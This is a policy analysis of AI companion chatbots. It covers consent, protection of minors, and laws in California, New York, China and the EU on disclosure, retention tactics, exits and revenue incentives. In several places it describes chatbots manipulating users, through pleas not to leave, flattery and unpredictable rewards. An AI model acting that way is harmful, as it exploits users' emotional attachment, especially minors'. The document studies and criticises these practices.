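A subscriber's consent covers the terms of the service least well. No subscriber negotiates how the character responds to goodbyes, what the company does with her secrets, or when it may change the character's personality. She accepts these terms all at once, before she is attached, and later she can refuse a change only by giving up the character. People also confide readily in chatbots. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, with warm and cold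 chatbots alike. Mill held that anyone who encourages another person to rely on him, and to plan her life accordingly, takes on new moral obligations towards her. By that standard, a company that sells a lifelong companion owes its users more than the contract requires.

Neither Mill nor Altman extends the argument from free choice to minors. A 15-year-old can reasonably choose to use a chatbot for homework or advice, but someone else has to set the terms for him. He cannot validly consent to a paid romance or to terms of service that adults do not read, and his wish to stay is weak evidence that staying is good for him.

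OpenAI bars the teen version of ChatGPT from using romantic language and from implying that it has feelings, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that the company could switch off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. Some adults want those features, so removing them for everyone would be hard to defend. But his point is a good reason to let adults turn them off for themselves.

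The teen restrictions may also be weaker than OpenAI says. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testers found safeguards that did not work as promised. The restrictions also apply only to users whom OpenAI identifies as minors. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says that users are automatically placed in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the software classifies them as under 18. Altman wrote that, when in doubt, the company would assume that the user is a minor and might sometimes ask for identification. This will annoy some adults, but they can prove their age, whereas a child misclassified as an adult gets a product that he is too young to agree to.

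## Rules and business models meant to change the incentive

Several governments have begun to set terms that subscribers cannot negotiate themselves. How much a measure weakens the loop that critics describe depends on which step it affects.

| Step in the loop | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|
| A firm sells a substitute for closeness | Bans on selling to minors, public or charitable provision |
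| Revenue depends on continued use | Payment by outcome, limits on selling chats |
| Design follows revenue | Bans on manipulative tactics, a duty of loyalty |
| The substitute displaces other company | Time limits, reminders to take a break |
| The user goes on paying | Easy exit, portable characters, help with leaving |

Most users already know that a character is software, so telling them does not fit any of these rows well. Yet all the main laws include some form of disclosure, and few address revenue.

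| Rules and date in force | Disclosure | Minors | Rewards or retention tactics | Leaving | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, 5 November 2025 | All users | Nothing specific | No | No | No |
| California SB 243, 1 January 2026 | Known minors and anyone likely to be misled | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, 2 February 2025 (manipulation) and 2 August 2026 (disclosure) | Unless obvious | Bars harmful exploitation of age | Bars manipulation that causes significant harm | No | No |
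| China's interim measures, 15 July 2026 | All users | No virtual partners or relatives | Bars inducing dependence | Service must stop on request | Parents can limit spending |
| New York minors' act, 1 January 2027 | No posing as human to minors | Twelve banned features | Bars flattery and emotional appeals to minors | Covers pleas to stay | State can recover profits from violations |
| California's Adam's Law, 1 July 2027 | Repeated notice to minors | Time limits, memory off by default | Bars urging minors to return often | Bars discouraging breaks | Bars selling minors' data, or purchases to "maintain" the bond |

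### The clause California dropped

SB 243 began as an attempt to regulate chatbot design. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that it originally required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more "engagement, usage, or response rates". A later version extended this to all users. Slot machines use the same kind of unpredictable rewards, as do the random card draws that Rauh and colleagues found in Linky.

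The clause was still in the bill in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) listed it first among the bill's provisions. Amendments on 4 September removed it, along with independent audits and regular reminders for adults. The Assembly then passed the bill 59 to 1.

One supporter, the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew its support because it thought the amendments had gutted the bill. In its letter, which appears in California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the group objects to weaker protection for minors, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of the audits, and a delay in reporting. These four main complaints do not include the reward clause, the part of the bill that dealt most directly with the incentive.

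The final text of California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, or if the company knows the user is a minor. The company must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company can meet all these requirements and still try as hard as it can to keep adults subscribed.

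### Reminders for everyone in New York

New York's first companion law covers adults. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. State legislator Alex Bores told Gothamist that the notice interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment" (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

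Character.AI's average user, who spends two hours a day on it, would see one notice. The notice may have little effect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts probably written by teenagers and found that people felt guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew the AI was artificial.

New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. That is enough to make a company show the notice, which costs almost nothing and does not affect its revenue.

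### Stricter rules for minors

Both states went much further for children in autumn 2026. On 10 September, California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to turn off notifications and long-term memory for users under 18 and limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. A company that does not establish users' ages must give adults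 most of the same protections, which would end romantic conversation for all its users. Companies that offer companion apps therefore have a strong reason to check ages.

The law has two weaknesses. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so it will apparently delete SB 243's rules for minors six months before its own duties start in July 2027. During that gap, neither law would require break reminders for children. The law also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. All mobile companion apps together earn about $600 million a year, so unless one of them grows enormously before then, the audits will cover OpenAI and Meta but no company that mainly sells companions.

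New York's governor signed the state's second law on 28 October. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text the legislature passed, covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. A chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with users under 18, flatter them, or ask about their feelings unless they raise the subject. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation and ask a court to take any profits from the violation and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Taking the profits comes closest to changing the incentive, because a company would not keep what it earned from the banned design.

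The New York law also bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 16-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday evening, the chatbot may not use that information on Tuesday night. Adam's Law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety. The case for limiting memory is also weak so far, because memory did not make the chatbot more engaging in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, though their participants were adults.

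Neither law expressly restores the clause on unpredictable rewards, even for children.

### China protects the goodbye

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and education, unless they involve such interaction.

They are the only rules in the table that directly protect an adult's ability to leave. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, the service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and the company may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. The most effective line in the farewell experiments, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", would seem to break this rule. Where possible, companies must also give notice before they close a service.

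Other articles forbid the company to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of its service. They also forbid it to cater to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The company must warn users who show signs of dependence, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines at about $1,500 to $15,000 if a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. About 63 subscribers paying $20 a month would cover a $15,000 fine in a year. The authorities can also shut a service down, which is a much more serious threat.

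In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for loose definitions and a crude test of who is vulnerable. They would also take a user's mental state into account. That would target protection better, but companies would have to assess their users' mental health, and many users might not want that.

The same rules ban content that offends "socialist core values" and require users to register with details such as an emergency contact. A government could adopt the right to an uninterrupted goodbye without the censorship. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the American laws. It describes the American approach as leaving adults to decide for themselves except in a crisis. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and uses the law to shape what they get.

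### Europe's threshold of harm

The EU has no law specifically on companion apps. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, which gives the ban far more force than China's. But a regulator might struggle to show that a clingy goodbye message caused significant harm, because the average effects in the trials were small. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

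European consumer law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a button for doing so. This helps people who regret a purchase right away, but the withdrawal period ends too early to protect subscribers who become attached over several months.

### Paying for recovery

None of these laws changes a company's incentive to keep adults subscribed, but a contract that pays for recovery could. In the earlier invented example, the average subscriber brought in $400 when 5% left each month, and $200 when a better design raised that share to 10%. An insurer paying $200 per recovery would make up the difference only if everyone who left the better app had recovered.

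Suppose instead that 5% of users leave each month for other reasons under either design, and the better design helps another 5% recover and leave. Half of the better design's users then leave because they have recovered, so it is more profitable only if the insurer pays more than $400 per recovery. At $500 per recovery, it brings in $200 + ½ × $500 = $450 per user.

But some people recover without help. Suppose that of every five users who leave the original app, two have recovered on their own, and the insurer cannot tell. Of every ten who leave the better app, seven have recovered, two on their own, as before, and five with the app's help.

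| Average income per subscriber | Original design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription only | $400 | $200 |
| Subscription and $500 per recovery, nobody recovers unaided | $400 | $450 |
| Subscription and $500 per recovery, some recover unaided | $600 | $550 |
| No subscription, $500 per recovery, some recover unaided | $200 | $350 |

The fee again rewards the original design, because the company collects it for recoveries it did nothing to cause. The insurer would have to pay about $667 before the better design earned the company more. Without the subscription, the company earns more from the better design at any fee. But it would make only $350, less than the $400 it could make by selling the original design to the public, so it would have little reason to sign.

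A company could also game the measurement. England's public talking-therapy service counts patients as recovered when their scores fall from above set thresholds to below them. For depression, the threshold is 10 on the PHQ-9. A company could recruit people who score 10 or 11, who need to improve only slightly, and avoid those who score 22. It could ask users to fill in the form after a pleasant chat, when they are in a better mood. Users attached to the character might say they feel better just to please it. To limit this, the insurer could have someone else administer the questionnaire, pay more for patients who start out worse, and hold back half the fee until a second test six months later.

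Tying payment to results is even harder for loneliness, because there is no agreed score at which it ends. Still, in 2015 a scheme in Worcestershire, England, called Reconnections began rewarding investors for lowering older people's scores on a loneliness questionnaire. It paid for help from human volunteers, and no companion app appears to have a similar contract.

### Public and charitable provision

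A public body or charity could supply AI companions without depending on subscription renewals. Since 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. In 2023 it announced a 95% reduction in loneliness, an implausibly large figure with no comparison group. It also cited use of the robot more than 30 times a day as a success.

A public buyer can also reward use, particularly if the supplier provides the figures. ElliQ's maker, for example, is a company that wants the state to renew its contract. A public service would do better to measure whether people saw more of their neighbours, and to offer a human visitor as well. A charity may also run out of money and close, which would hurt attached users as much as a company's bankruptcy would.

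### Taking the character elsewhere

Data portability would let a subscriber move her chats and her character's memories to another company. This would weaken the monopoly a company gains once only its character has a record of her life. If Replika doubled its price, she could move her character, Bud, to Nomi. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends portable data, user-controlled memory, and technical and emotional support for users who leave.

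Existing law already lets users take some of their data with them. China's rules let users copy and delete their chat records. The EU's data protection law, under which Italy fined Luka, gives people a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. That clearly covers what a user wrote, but it is less clear whether it covers the character's replies or the profile the company built from the chats. The character's manner also depends on the model, as GPT-4o's users found, so the character might seem unfamiliar on another app even with a perfect copy of the chats.

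Portability helps people switch companies more than it helps them quit. If companies have to compete for subscribers who can leave easily, they may lower their prices or make their characters even harder to give up. Someone who wants to quit needs other help, such as a pause in payments, a gradual reduction in messages, or an archive she can keep without the character asking her to come back.

### A duty of loyalty

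Privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under this rule, a company that people trust with their data and experiences should not use that data or design its product in ways that conflict with their best interests. In the invented example, a loyal company that knew of both designs would have to choose the one that helps more people recover, even though that design earns $200 less per subscriber.

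Lina Khan and David Pozen had already objected to a similar proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors owe duties to shareholders, and that a firm whose profits depend on exploiting users cannot easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. This is a strong objection to relying on companies to be loyal voluntarily, but it is weaker against a duty that courts enforce, because shareholders have no right to profits from breaking the law.

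A breach of the duty would still be hard to prove. A court would need the company's own test results to show that it knew one version left people better off and sold the other. A company might respond by not measuring wellbeing, so the duty would have to require companies to measure it.

Limits on selling chats are much easier to enforce. China bars companies from giving chats to third parties unless the user clearly agrees or the law provides otherwise, and in the United States, Adam's Law bars the sale of children's data. If Adam's Law had covered adults, Character.AI's users would have had a stronger case in its bankruptcy, although the privacy ombudsman would still have had to consider whether transferring the whole business counted as a sale. These limits remove one reason for companies to keep people confiding, but they also make companies more dependent on subscriptions and therefore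 on renewals.

### What the rules could take away

A rule meant to prevent dependence can also take away comfort. In the Reddit posts, teenagers describe using companions to rehearse difficult conversations and explore who they are, but they also describe distress caused by them. Under New York's new law, a chatbot could not ask a withdrawn 15-year-old how he was feeling unless he brought it up. That may stop an app from coaxing him to confide in it, but it also rules out the question when asking would be kind.

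Industry groups complain that the wording is too broad. Sepe (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argues that vague definitions will discourage useful AI for young people and that the rules should apply only to those under 13. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring and accessibility tools. Both groups have a commercial interest, but independent observers share some of the concern. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

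American laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's reward clause would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply to limits on speech. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) included this argument a week after the clause was removed, and noted that courts had blocked two other California laws meant to protect people online.

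The objection is strongest against bans on flattery or expressions of feeling, because they regulate what a chatbot says. A limit on coins, streaks and random prizes mostly regulates how a product rewards its users, and a legislature could write one without mentioning conversation. Rules on billing and cancellation are even less open to the objection.

Strict rules may also send people to less careful sellers. Latham & Watkins thinks China's measures probably do not reach companies based abroad, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a model at home. A teenager whose ChatGPT session ends after an hour may open an app that ignores California's rules. Regulators can make it harder to switch to such apps by regulating app stores. China, for example, requires stores to check an app's safety assessment before listing it.

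### No evidence of effect yet

No published study appears to show that any of these laws has made users less lonely or less dependent. Most are too new, and two have not taken effect. The closest evidence comes from video games. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play from before and after China limited minors' gaming time in 2019, and found no sign that heavy play had fallen in the part of the industry they studied. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children.

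California will learn little from the reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027. Companies will count how often they referred users to a crisis service, but that number could rise because more users were in danger or because the software got better at detecting danger. Companies will not have to report how long users stay subscribed, how many try to leave, or whether they see their friends. China's safety assessments cover hours of use, but companies submit them to regulators, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

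The right to end a chat without interruption would be the easiest rule to test. Researchers could use Chinese companion apps to repeat the farewell tests that De Freitas and colleagues ran. If the Chinese apps let users leave without trying to keep them, the rule would have changed the design. Finding out whether those users then called a friend would take a longer study.
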